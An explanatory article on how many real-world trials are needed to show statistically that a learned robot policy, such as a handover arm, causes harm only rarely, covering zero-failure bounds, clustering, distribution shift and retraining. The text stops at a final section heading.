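# Verifying Rare Unsafe Robot Behaviour from Few Real-World Trials

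## What does it mean to verify that a robot is rarely unsafe?

Verifying that a robot is rarely unsafe means showing, with evidence an outsider could check, that it causes harm no more often than a stated rate. Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes how robots that once repeated fixed motions on assembly lines are moving into homes, offices and shops. The programs that run them are increasingly trained on data instead of built from an engineer's rules. Such a program, called a learned controller or policy, turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Nobody can tell from its numerical weights what it will do in a new situation, so most of the evidence about its safety comes from running it. Agia separates the capability a policy shows in demonstrations from its reliability in use, where conditions vary and small errors compound. Rare harm is a problem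 of reliability, because a policy can act safely in every test and still injure someone once in ten thousand uses.

Suppose a robot arm hands objects to people across a counter. A trial is one run of a fixed policy on the physical robot from a defined start to a defined end. In this example, it starts when the gripper closes on the object and ends when the person holds the object and the arm has withdrawn. An unsafe event is an outcome that the testers define as unacceptable before they begin, which here is contact with the person above a force limit. A trial without an unsafe event is a clean trial. The operator wants at most 1 unsafe event in 10,000 handovers and can pay for 300 real trials.

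Whether the robot meets that target depends on where it works. The operating distribution is the mix of situations the robot will meet in use, with their frequencies, such as how often the object is a mug or a pair of scissors, and how often the person reaches early, looks away or wears gloves. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a trial drawn from this mix contains an unsafe event, so the target is p ≤ 0.0001. Testers can't observe p directly, so they use trial outcomes to compute an upper bound, the largest failure probability still compatible with the results. The error level, α, sets how strictly to interpret "compatible". It is the chance testers accept that the test procedure passes a robot that misses the target, usually 5%.

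### Finding, comparing and bounding

Robot testers call three different jobs "evaluation", and it is easy to mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

Discovery means finding a failure. To provoke one, a tester will use wet mugs, ask volunteers to snatch them, and dim the lights. A single hard contact proves that the failure exists, and an engineer may learn from the recording how to prevent it. But the tester chose those conditions because they looked dangerous, so five hard contacts in 50 such trials do not imply that one handover in ten goes wrong in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, the tester would need to know how common each condition is and reweight the results accordingly. A search that finds no failures is just as hard to turn into a rate, because the result depends so much on how inventive the tester was.

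Comparison means showing that one policy beats another, so the absolute numbers hardly matter. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a Toyota Research Institute study of policies pretrained on many tasks at once, notes that making a task easier or harder moves the success rate up or down, so it focuses on which policy does better under the same conditions. If a new handover policy cuts hard contacts from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, that is a real improvement, but the rate is still a hundred times the target.

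Bounding means finding an upper bound on p itself. The tester draws situations from the operating distribution, keeps the policy fixed, counts the unsafe events and computes the bound from that count. Only bounding supports a claim that unsafe behaviour is rare, because that claim is about how often it happens in real use. Bounding also needs the most trials of the three, since rare events hardly ever occur during testing.

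### What to settle before the first trial

If the unsafe event is defined vaguely, even honest testers can settle its meaning afterwards in the robot's favour. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and the third a success. In their model report for a different task, placing an energy bar on a tray, collisions with other items did not count as failures. That criterion is legitimate for a study of task success, but the resulting success rate gives no information about collisions. For the handover robot, the testers have to write down the force limit, the parts of the body it applies to and the sensor that measures it. The definition should also specify severity, because contact that bruises and contact that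 breaks a finger are separate events with different probabilities, and an operator is unlikely to want the same target for both.

Human scoring is probably too coarse for an event this rare. When the TRI LBM Team had a second group of people re-check about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, they disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases. If scorers reported hard contacts wrongly at that rate, then for a robot exactly on target, false alarms would outnumber real events by about 230 to 1. An instrument with a written threshold does better. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example in which a robot pushes a bowl across a table. A sensor on the arm read around 20 with no contact and above 500 with contact, and a program flagged any run in which the reading passed 100 while the gripper was below a set height.

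A failure rate also needs a specified unit of exposure. At 20 handovers an hour, 1 event in 10,000 handovers is 1 event in 500 hours, or about three months of eight-hour working days. When the counter gets busier, the hourly rate rises even though the policy is the same, while the rate per handover stays constant as long as the faster pace doesn't change the handovers themselves.

Then the testers have to freeze the software, because each checkpoint, a snapshot saved during training, is a different policy. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on a control interface for mobile robot arms, reports 20 real trials per task for each of three checkpoints and keeps the results separate instead of pooling all 60. It also warns that reporting the best of the three biases the rates upward. Retraining on the same data produces a new policy too, and the TRI LBM Team point out that their intervals cover one set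 of trained weights and not the variation between training runs. If a hard contact occurs in trial 180 of a safety test and the engineers repair its cause, the 179 clean trials before it don't count as trials of the repaired policy.

Test conditions are harder to keep fixed than code. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on four starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, they set up the same four arrangements again, and the policy failed 8 times out of 8. A policy with a true success rate of 65% would fail all eight trials less than once in 4,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation. Something in the room that nobody had listed as a condition must have mattered. A bound for the handover robot therefore needs a description of the counter, the lighting, the objects and the people, and it no longer holds when one of these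 changes in a way that affects the policy. The shirt-folding trials show that testers may not know which changes those are.

### What a confidence statement means for one robot

Suppose the robot completes all 300 handovers without a failure. At the 5% error level, the upper bound on its failure probability is then about 1%, a hundred times the target. A robot that fails once in 100 handovers would complete 300 without a failure only about 5% of the time, so the testers can rule out failure probabilities above 1%. But a robot that fails once in 1,000 handovers, still ten times too often, would complete all 300 without a failure 74% of the time, so the test gives little evidence against a failure rate that high.

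The 5% means that a tester who always uses this procedure will state a bound below the true failure probability in at most 5% of tests, whichever robot they test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's failure probability is below 1%, because that failure probability is a fixed number that is either within the bound or above it.

To state a probability for this one robot, the tester can take the Bayesian approach, which requires saying before the trials how plausible each value of p is. For rare events, this starting assumption can outweigh the data. Both the TRI LBM Team and Kress-Gazit and colleagues start from a uniform assumption, under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. That does little harm when the rates in question are around 50%. For the handover robot, however, it puts the probability that the robot meets the target at 1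 in 10,000 before the first trial and only about 3% after 300 clean ones. A tester who started with more confidence in the robot would get a much higher probability from the same 300 trials.

The bound is also an average over the operating distribution, so it doesn't limit the risk to any one person. If one kind of customer accounts for 1 handover in 1,000 and the robot strikes that customer every tenth time, those strikes alone occur in 1 handover in 10,000. The robot can then meet its target exactly while being plainly dangerous to a small group. The bound applies only to the arm that was tested. Extending it to a second arm, with a worn gripper or a camera mounted slightly differently, requires a further assumption that the trials did not test.

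### How researchers test robot policies now

Published trial counts are small. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on policies for multi-fingered hands, of which 89 report experiments on a real robot. Nineteen of these don't state the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a count for each reported rate, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. For robot manipulation more broadly, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically run 20 to 30 real trials when comparing policies. With so few trials, even the ordinary success rate can be estimated only roughly. For example, one result in *SuperSuit*, 17 successes in 20 trials, gives a 95% interval for the success rate of 64.0 to 94.8%.

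In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues made recommendations to address this looseness. They asked researchers to write the success criteria in advance, to match starting conditions with image overlays, and to alternate between policies within one session without telling the evaluator which policy is running. They also asked for raw counts with a statistical analysis and a description of how the robot failed. As Abuelsamen observes, they set no minimum number of trials. A year later, the TRI LBM Team put much of this into practice and chose to run 50 real trials per task, policy and condition. For each starting arrangement, the evaluator ran every policy in random order before moving on to the next arrangement. The study included 1,800 real trials in total.

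Fifty trials with that much care can distinguish policies that differ a lot, but smaller differences need more trials. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. The TRI LBM Team see a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise", and much current work on evaluation tries to make comparisons from few trials more reliable. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), for instance, gives a method for determining which of two policies is better. The method scores partial progress, and the paper reports savings of up to 70% compared with standard fixed-size tests.

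Several features that make these experiments good for comparing policies make them unsuitable for bounding rare harm. The TRI LBM Team aimed for tasks that policies complete about half the time, because relative success rates are most informative there, but a handover robot fit for use should succeed almost every time. When choosing which altered conditions to test, they avoided changes that would cause failures from many starts, since those give a weaker signal for comparison. A safety tester who did the same could exclude the cases that matter. Their 5% error level also limits the chance of wrongly declaring two policies different, which is a different mistake from declaring an unsafe robot safe.

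Gao and colleagues put the upper bound on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and at 5.8% after 50. The lower of these bounds is still 580 times the handover target.

Collision counts from Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how little a small experiment can establish about harm, even when evaluators record it. Three policies flipped pancakes with a pair of robot arms, and the evaluators noted whether the robot collided with anything. Policy A had no collisions in 18 trials, policy B had 2 in 17 and policy C had none in 23. C's record is compatible with a collision in roughly one trial out of eight. The counts also don't show that B is worse than C, because if the two collided equally often, both collisions would fall among B's trials about 17% of the time. C also had by far the lowest success rate, completing the task in 4 of 23 trials, so a ranking by success would not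 have matched a ranking by collisions.

Research on handovers provides even less evidence. The handover papers in Abuelsamen's survey study passing objects between robot hands, not to people, and none measures contact quality. The best real-world result the survey cites for a slippery object is 10 successes in 10 attempts, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

Because real trials are slow and expensive, researchers add simulated ones; the TRI LBM Team ran more than 47,000 in a hand-built physics simulator. A world model is an alternative that learns from data to predict what will follow from a robot's actions, often in the form of video. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that these predictions must not only look plausible but also change in the right way when the action changes. Engineers use world models to train a policy on predicted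 consequences instead of real ones, and to test a policy by running it inside the model and counting failures. If the model gets contact forces wrong during training, later trials on the physical robot may still expose the bad policy, but the same error during testing directly affects the safety claim. That claim therefore depends on how well the model predicts this robot's failures.

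## How many trials without a failure does a claim require?

If testers rely only on real trials, they can work out the cost of a safety claim before running any. A robot with failure probability p completes one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p. Provided the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the next, it completes n trials cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the testers pass the robot only if all n trials are clean. A robot that barely misses the target then passes with a probability of almost exactly (1 − p)^n, where p is the target, and a worse robot passes less often. To keep that chance at or below the error level α, the testers need

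n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so a claim at the 5% error level requires about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, whereas lowering the error level from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials at 5% error level | Clean trials at 1% error level | Non-stop testing time at 5%, five minutes per trial |
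|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 104 days |

The handover robot needs the 29,956 trials in the bottom row. They would take 104 days of continuous operation, or 312 eight-hour shifts, and someone would have to stand at the counter and take an object from the arm in every trial. Machine time is only part of the cost, since Gao and colleagues also count equipment, energy and the people who supervise the robot and reset the scene. A budget of 300 trials is enough for the second row, which requires 299.

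Solving the same equation for p gives the upper bound after n clean trials, 1 − α^(1/n). This formula produced the bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, and it gives 0.99% after 300. The testers could instead keep the target and calculate the error level that 300 clean trials support. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 handovers has a 97% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so passing robots on that record means accepting an error level of 97%.

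Each handover counts as one trial, however many sensor readings it produces. A force sensor may take a thousand readings a second, so 300 handovers yield millions of readings, nearly all of them harmless. But the readings within one handover depend on each other, and the claim is about handovers. Similarly, in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) count all the images a robot collects on one run through an environment as a single data point, because only the runs are independent of each other.

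### Why a cleverer test doesn't lower the number

The formula came from a test that passes a robot if every trial is clean, but the same limit applies to any other test that passes a robot after n clean trials. A robot just over the target produces n clean trials with probability (1 − p)^n, and the test then passes it. If that probability exceeds α, the test's error rate is higher than its users claim. This holds whatever the test computes, and whether the testers fixed n in advance or decided when to stop by looking at the results.

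Using force traces, video and the distance between gripper and fingers, as well as the failure count, is not enough by itself to verify a very low failure rate from few trials. Suppose one robot never makes a hard contact, and a second behaves exactly the same except that it strikes the person in 1 handover in 10,000, at random. Over 300 trials, the second robot has a 97% chance of never striking anyone, in which case its recordings look just like the first robot's. Any test must therefore pass the second robot at least 97% as often as it passes the first. If the test may pass the second robot in at most 5% of cases, it can pass the first in at most 5.2%.

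Running 300 trials is barely better than running none. Passing 5% of robots at random, without testing them, would also be valid at the 5% error level, and would pass a perfect robot 5% of the time. The highest chance that a valid test can give a perfect robot of passing rises to 14% with 10,000 trials and 37% with 20,000, and reaches 100% only at 29,956.

A learned policy that goes wrong only when a customer in reflective gloves reaches early for a pair of scissors would behave much like the second robot, so the example is less contrived than it may look. To get below the floor, a tester has to assume something that rules such robots out, for instance that hard contacts never happen without a larger number of near misses. Some such assumptions are reasonable, but they have to be defended separately because the clean trials don't provide evidence for them.

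### Bounds when some trials fail

Real tests don't always come out clean. Suppose k of the n trials contain an unsafe event. The standard upper bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α. It is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. For k = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, and the equation becomes the zero-failure rule. One hard contact in 300 handovers raises the upper bound from 0.99% to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. This bound is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial formula itself and not a bell-curve approximation, which breaks down when failures are few.

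Clopper and Pearson's bound is also slightly cautious. Failures come in whole numbers, so the real chance of an error is usually below 5%. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) remove this extra caution for policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations. They use a little-known bound that adds a random number U, drawn between 0 and 1, to the count of successes. Setting U to zero gives Clopper and Pearson's bound. When U is drawn at random, the error level is exactly 5%, and no other bound with that error level is closer to the true success rate on average.

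They also provide software that calculates, before any trial, how far below the true success rate the bound will fall on average in the worst case. A tester can use this to choose the number of trials. In simulation, they computed 100 bounds for each of five tasks, using 40 runs per bound. For each task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds held, against a nominal 95, while the raw success rate overestimated the true rate about half the time.

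On hardware, Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with other objects on the table, but in only 4 of 50 when one of those objects was also red. The lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, so an operator who requires 60% can use the policy only in the first setting. For requirements of this size, 50 trials with a tight bound are sensible.

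For rare harm, the same method gives an upper bound of 1 − (α/(1 − U))^(1/n) after n clean trials, which depends heavily on the random draw U. For 300 clean handovers, a draw of 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.99% to 0.76%, and a draw of 0.9 lowers it to 0.23%. If U exceeds 0.95, which happens one time in twenty, the bound is zero, and the testers would state that the robot cannot fail on the basis of 300 trials and a lucky draw. The procedure as a whole still errs only 5% of the time. Its chance of confirming the handover target after 300 clean trials is 5.2%, exactly the ceiling from the argument about the two robots, so even the best possible performance is of little use here. Two operators with identical records could also receive very different bounds, and it's hard to imagine a regulator accepting that.

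### The chance that a good robot passes

A good robot can also fail the test. Suppose the target is 1 failure in 1,000 trials, the testers require 2,995 clean trials, and the robot's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than it needs to be. The robot will complete all the trials without a failure 74% of the time. The other 26% of the time, the testers will see at least one hard contact and reject it, even though it meets the target.

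Allowing one failure makes the same good robot more likely to pass, but the test must be longer to keep the error level at 5%. Clopper and Pearson's equation gives 4,742 trials, and the robot then passes about 92% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a target of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a robot at 1 in 10,000 passes | Chance that a robot at 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
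| 1 | 4,742 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 99.9% | 57% |

The last column shows that a robot twice as safe as required will probably fail each of the first three tests and has only a slightly better than even chance of passing the longest. The handover target requires ten times as many trials, but a robot with the same safety margin has the same chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure, the handover robot would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 284,000, roughly 28 times lower than the target. The zero-failure test therefore needs the fewest trials, but it only suits a manufacturer who has good reason to think the robot is far safer than required.

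The testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 clean trials, see a hard contact in trial 2,000, and decide to carry on to 4,742 with one failure allowed. Either plan alone has a 5% chance of passing a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the target, but being prepared to switch raises that chance to 7.6%, because the robot gets a second chance to pass. Repeating the whole test is worse, since the same robot has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and a report that mentions only the pass would look flawless. Vincent and colleagues also warn against running trials until enough of them turn out well, and they recommend writing down, before testing, the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions.

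### Rates per hour, and what software engineers found in 1993

If a robot works among people all day and has no natural unit like the handover, its target is a failure rate per hour. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli derived the hourly version from the same binomial formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is almost equal to e^(−Kpt) for small p. Writing λ for the hourly failure rate Kp and setting the result to α gives t = −ln α / λ, or about 3/λ hours at the 5% error level.

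At 20 handovers an hour, the target of one event in 10,000 handovers is equivalent to one event in 500 hours. The test's 29,956 handovers would take 1,498 hours, all without an event. Those hours count as evidence only if the robot is as busy in the test as it will be in use.

Butler and Finelli were writing about aircraft, where the requirement was a failure probability of about one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy on a test bench would run for more than a million years before its first expected failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. Waiting for a single failure says very little about the rate, so they also designed a proper test to tell such a system from one ten times worse. It waits for three failures and takes 342 years with the same 10,000 copies. In that test they accept a 5% risk of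 rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. (They use α for the first of these risks, the reverse of its meaning here.)

Butler and Finelli classify systems by hourly failure rate and call anything above one failure per thousand hours "low reliability". The handover target of two failures per thousand hours falls in this class. It is modest by aviation standards, but 300 trials are still too few to verify it. Butler and Finelli make an exception for programs that run rarely in service but quickly in testing. A system that receives one input a month and can process it in a tenth of a second could be shown to meet even the aviation requirement after about 16 days of expected testing. A robot arm produces evidence much more slowly, because a physical handover takes as long in the laboratory as it does in service, and resetting the mug adds time to each trial.

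They also looked at two ways around the problem, and robot engineers are likely to think of both.

If each version of a system is better than the last, throwing away the clean trials from before a repair seems wasteful. Reliability growth models try to use them by fitting a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extending it to the current one. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. They found that 23 repairs would bring the program to the aviation requirement, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years.

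Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report diminishing returns from testing and repairing a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th, the ratio had grown to about 70. Frequent faults show up first, so each further improvement takes longer to find and adds less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini add that most growth models assume repairs succeed, although a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size. This risk is probably greater with a learned policy, because retraining can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure it was meant to fix.

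The other way to reduce the number of trials is to test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the handover policy makes a dangerous movement at most once in 100 handovers, and a separate force monitor fails to stop at most one dangerous movement in 100. Together they would cause harm at most once in 10,000 handovers. The testers could check the policy in 368 handovers and the monitor in 368 provoked dangerous movements, with no failures in either test and the error level split between them. The total of 736 trials is more than the budget, but about a fortieth of the 29,956 needed to test the combined rate directly.

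Multiplying the two figures assumes that the monitor does just as well in the handovers where the policy goes wrong. If an awkward grip both causes the movement and hides the contact from the sensor, the policy and the monitor fail together. Butler and Finelli analyse this problem for aircraft computers that run several independently written programs and take a vote. They describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and coincident failures were far more frequent than independence would predict. An experiment can expose dependence that strong, but showing that dependence is weak enough requires testing the combined system at the rate the claim is about. For the handover robot, that means the full 29,956 trials again. A monitor may well make the robot safer, but multiplying the two figures doesn't give a tested result.

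### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini ask how long a system is likely to keep running without a failure after a given period of clean operation, which is easier to grasp than an upper bound. They take a Bayesian approach and start by assuming that all failure rates are equally plausible. If t₀ hours have passed without a failure, the chance of t more clean hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of running cleanly for another t₀ hours. After 300 clean handovers, the robot has about a 50% chance of completing the next 300 without a hard contact and about a 3% chance of completing the next 10,000.

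They concede that their starting assumption is "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about what they have built. So they also try more optimistic assumptions, and ask what a person would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the person had to start out believing that the chance was already 46%. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so the main dispute would be over what justified the initial 46%.

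Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, partly to correct writers who had cited them as saying that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Their earlier paper set no such limit. It showed how much failure-free operation each claim needs at each level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether they could run that much. The table at the start of this section is best read the same way. A laboratory with a hundred identical arms and a hundred volunteers could run 29,956 handovers in about a day, although it would then have to argue that the arms are identical.

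The same arithmetic applies to safety standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but its guidance acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### The same calculation for cars

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this argument to self-driving cars, calculating how far they would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at the 5% error level, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

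Bounding the rate of a more common event takes far fewer miles. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the rule requires 3.9 million miles without one, or two months with the same fleet. For reported crashes, it requires 1.6 million miles, or one month. The handover testers have a similar choice when they set the force limit, because a claim about light contact will usually have a looser target, which 300 trials are more likely to meet. But a low rate of light contacts doesn't establish the stricter bound needed for fractures unless somebody can show how the two rates are related.

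Kalra and Paddock regard the clean-mile figures as a minimum, since a real fleet will have fatal crashes. They therefore also calculate what it takes to show that a car is better than human drivers when it does sometimes kill. If its true fatality rate is 20% below the human one, demonstrating the difference takes about 5 billion miles, and even then the test succeeds only half the time. For an 80% chance of success the distance rises to 11 billion miles, which would keep the hundred cars busy for about 500 years. With a 5% improvement it is 215 billion miles. Their formula for the number of miles is

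n = λ₁ · ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the benchmark rate, λ₁ is the car's true rate, and z₁ and z₂ are constants set by the error level and by the desired chance of passing (1.645 for 5% and 0.842 for 80%). The difference between the two rates is in the denominator and squared, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the distance.

The formula also applies to handovers. A robot that makes a hard contact in 0.8 of every 10,000 handovers has a rate 20% below the target. Testers would need about 1.24 million trials to give it an 80% chance of passing, which would take nearly twelve years at five minutes per trial. If its true rate were a tenth of the target, about 47,000 trials would give it a 92% chance. A robot that is only slightly safer than the target therefore needs far more trials than one that is much safer, and making the robot much safer may cost a manufacturer less than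 running the extra trials.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, a distance that looked impossible for a test fleet ten years earlier. But their figure assumes no deaths and a system that stays the same throughout. Waymo also drove these miles in service, so they cannot answer Kalra and Paddock's question, which was what could be shown before the public shared the road with the cars.

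## What if the trials are not independent or not representative?

The 29,956 clean handovers support the target only if the trials are independent of each other, come from the same mix of situations as real use, and all run the same policy. The testers must also notice every unsafe event and report every trial. Real robot tests can break any of these conditions, and a record with no failures often won't show that they did.

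### Trials that share a session

Suppose the testers run their 300 handovers in 10 sessions of 30. Within a session, the lighting, the camera mounting, the volunteer and the objects stay much the same. A camera that slips by a few millimetres at the start of a session affects all 30 handovers. Thirty safe handovers from one session are therefore weaker evidence than 30 from 30 different sessions.

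Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 30 trials per session and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 trials count as about 77 and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.8%. Fitting more handovers into the same ten sessions would help little, because the effective sample size would stay below 10/ρ, or 100. Spreading the same 300 trials over 60 sessions of five would raise it to about 214.

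Correlations can be far higher than 0.1. Kress-Gazit and colleagues first ran their shirt-folding policy, the one that later failed 8 times out of 8, five times from each of five starting arrangements. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three of the arrangements but in only 3 of 10 runs from the other two. These counts imply a ρ of roughly 0.57 to 0.75, so the 25 runs are worth six to eight independent ones for predicting success from a new arrangement.

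The design effect is only a rough guide for rare events. It describes the spread of an average, but the zero-failure bound depends on the chance that whole sessions pass without a failure, which ρ alone doesn't determine. With ρ at 0.1, ten sessions of 30 trials with no failures give a bound of 2.2% if each session's risk follows a beta distribution, a common smooth model. The bound is 3.4% if a fault is instead either present or absent for a whole session. Under this second model, a robot arm that exactly meets the target would be harmless in 999 sessions out of 1,000 and strike one person in ten in the remaining session. Ten sessions would have a 99% chance of missing the fault.

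The testers also cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because the outcomes don't vary between or within sessions. They can instead check a measurement that does vary, such as peak contact force. If its average shifts between sessions by more than the spread within sessions would explain, the trials are clustered. But the correlation for ordinary forces may differ from the correlation for hard contacts, so this check is better for detecting clustering than for correcting for it. A cautious tester treats each session as a single data point. Ten clean sessions then show only that at most 26% of sessions contain an unsafe event.

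*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* takes this approach by averaging each object's trials from five starting positions into one score.

Automation makes trials faster and reduces human work, but it can also make the trials less independent. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) let robots work without anyone resetting the table, so each trial started from the scene the previous one left. A station completed 23.0 trials an hour, against 14.8 with manual resets, and human work fell from four hours to five minutes per 100 trials. But a cup that rolls into a corner can affect every trial after it. Sandhu and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by interleaving policies, but they acknowledge that some remains and still recommend tests from controlled starting states.

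In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, consecutive jobs in a run are also not independent. The paper recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit or modelling the dependence, and warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable when there are few runs. Tests that permit early stopping do not avoid this problem, since the proof in *Beyond Binary Success* also assumes that each new trial is independent of the earlier ones.

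### Situations the test leaves out

An upper bound applies to the mix of situations that the testers sampled. If the mix in use is different, then

p_use ≤ p_test + d,

where d is the share of handovers that would have to change to make the two mixes identical. Suppose the testers leave out customers in gloves, who account for 2% of handovers, and the robot strikes one gloved customer in 50. Those strikes alone amount to 4 in 10,000 handovers, four times the target, and no number of trials with bare hands would reveal them. To rely on the formula alone, the testers would need d to be well below 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the traffic at a shop counter that precisely.

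Engineers can make a test too easy without meaning to. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people who work closely with a robot know how to set up the scene for success, and recommend that someone else run the evaluation. *ScaleEvals*, by Sandhu and colleagues, shows how much test conditions can affect success rates. It tested five policies on 20 fixed tasks with manual resets, and again on tasks that software generated from the objects on the table. The two rankings nearly agreed, but the best policy succeeded in 31.6% of the fixed trials and 13.1% of the generated ones. Another fell from 12.5% to 0.6%. Software graded the generated tasks and people graded the fixed ones, but that can't explain the drop, because the software was more lenient. So a test can rank policies almost correctly and still give success rates several times higher than they achieve elsewhere.

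Using volunteers can also make the trials less representative. Someone who knows that the arm is under test will probably watch the gripper, wait for it to stop and keep the other hand away, while a customer talking on the phone does none of this. After a few dozen handovers, volunteers also know the arm's timing. If their reaching times become steadier over a session, they are learning, and their first handovers better represent real use. The testers can also film people taking objects from a human clerk, count how often they reach early or look away, and reproduce those frequencies in the test.

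A person who reaches early changes the scene after the robot has started to act, which is difficult for a policy to handle. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of cases that differed only in whether a controlled change occurred during the task. Every policy succeeded less often with the change. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%, and MolmoAct2 failed about a fifth of the cases it had solved without the change. These are task failures, not injuries, but they suggest that a test with volunteers who wait patiently leaves out a hard part of the job.

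The mix of conditions keeps changing once the robot is in service. Customers wear gloves in winter, the shop stocks a new mug, and regular customers stop paying attention. An operator can log object types, reaching times and contact forces and compare them with the test records. If these have shifted, the old bound may not cover current use. The operator can also repeat trials from a fixed set of starting arrangements, but this only catches large changes. Eight repeats exposed the collapse of the shirt-folding policy, but they would almost never reveal a rise in hard contacts from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

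*Mulligan* (2026), a paper on collecting training data with robots, uses blind, interleaved trials to guard against drift, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend. These trials keep comparisons between policies fair, because drift affects all the policies in much the same way, but they are less helpful for bounding how often any one policy behaves unsafely.

### When the policy changes

A higher task success rate after retraining does not justify applying the old policy's safety bound to the new one. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) report that the benchmarks that check safety separately from task success all show that policies which complete more tasks are not safer.

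Some updates do leave the evidence valid. If the engineers have changed only the logging code, they can feed recorded sensor readings to the new version and check that it produces the same actions. More generally, if the new version's actions differ from the old one's in at most a share d of handovers, the new failure probability is at most the old one plus d, because both versions move the arm identically until their actions differ. The engineers can estimate d without moving the arm, since the recorded readings stay valid until the first difference. Showing that d is at most 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 recorded handovers without a difference. A robot in service can collect these far more cheaply than a laboratory can.

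A retrained network will usually fail this check on the first recording, because retraining slightly changes nearly all of its outputs. The engineers would then have to argue that these small differences never matter near a person's fingers, which they can't show by replaying recordings.

Evaluators could instead make a claim about the training procedure by retraining the policy several times and testing each result. Each training run then forms a cluster, so the design effect applies to 300 trials spread across ten retrained policies just as it does to 300 trials spread across ten sessions. The real-world intervals in *Mulligan* and those of the TRI LBM Team do not include variation between training runs, because each policy comes from a single run.

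### Unsafe events that nobody notices

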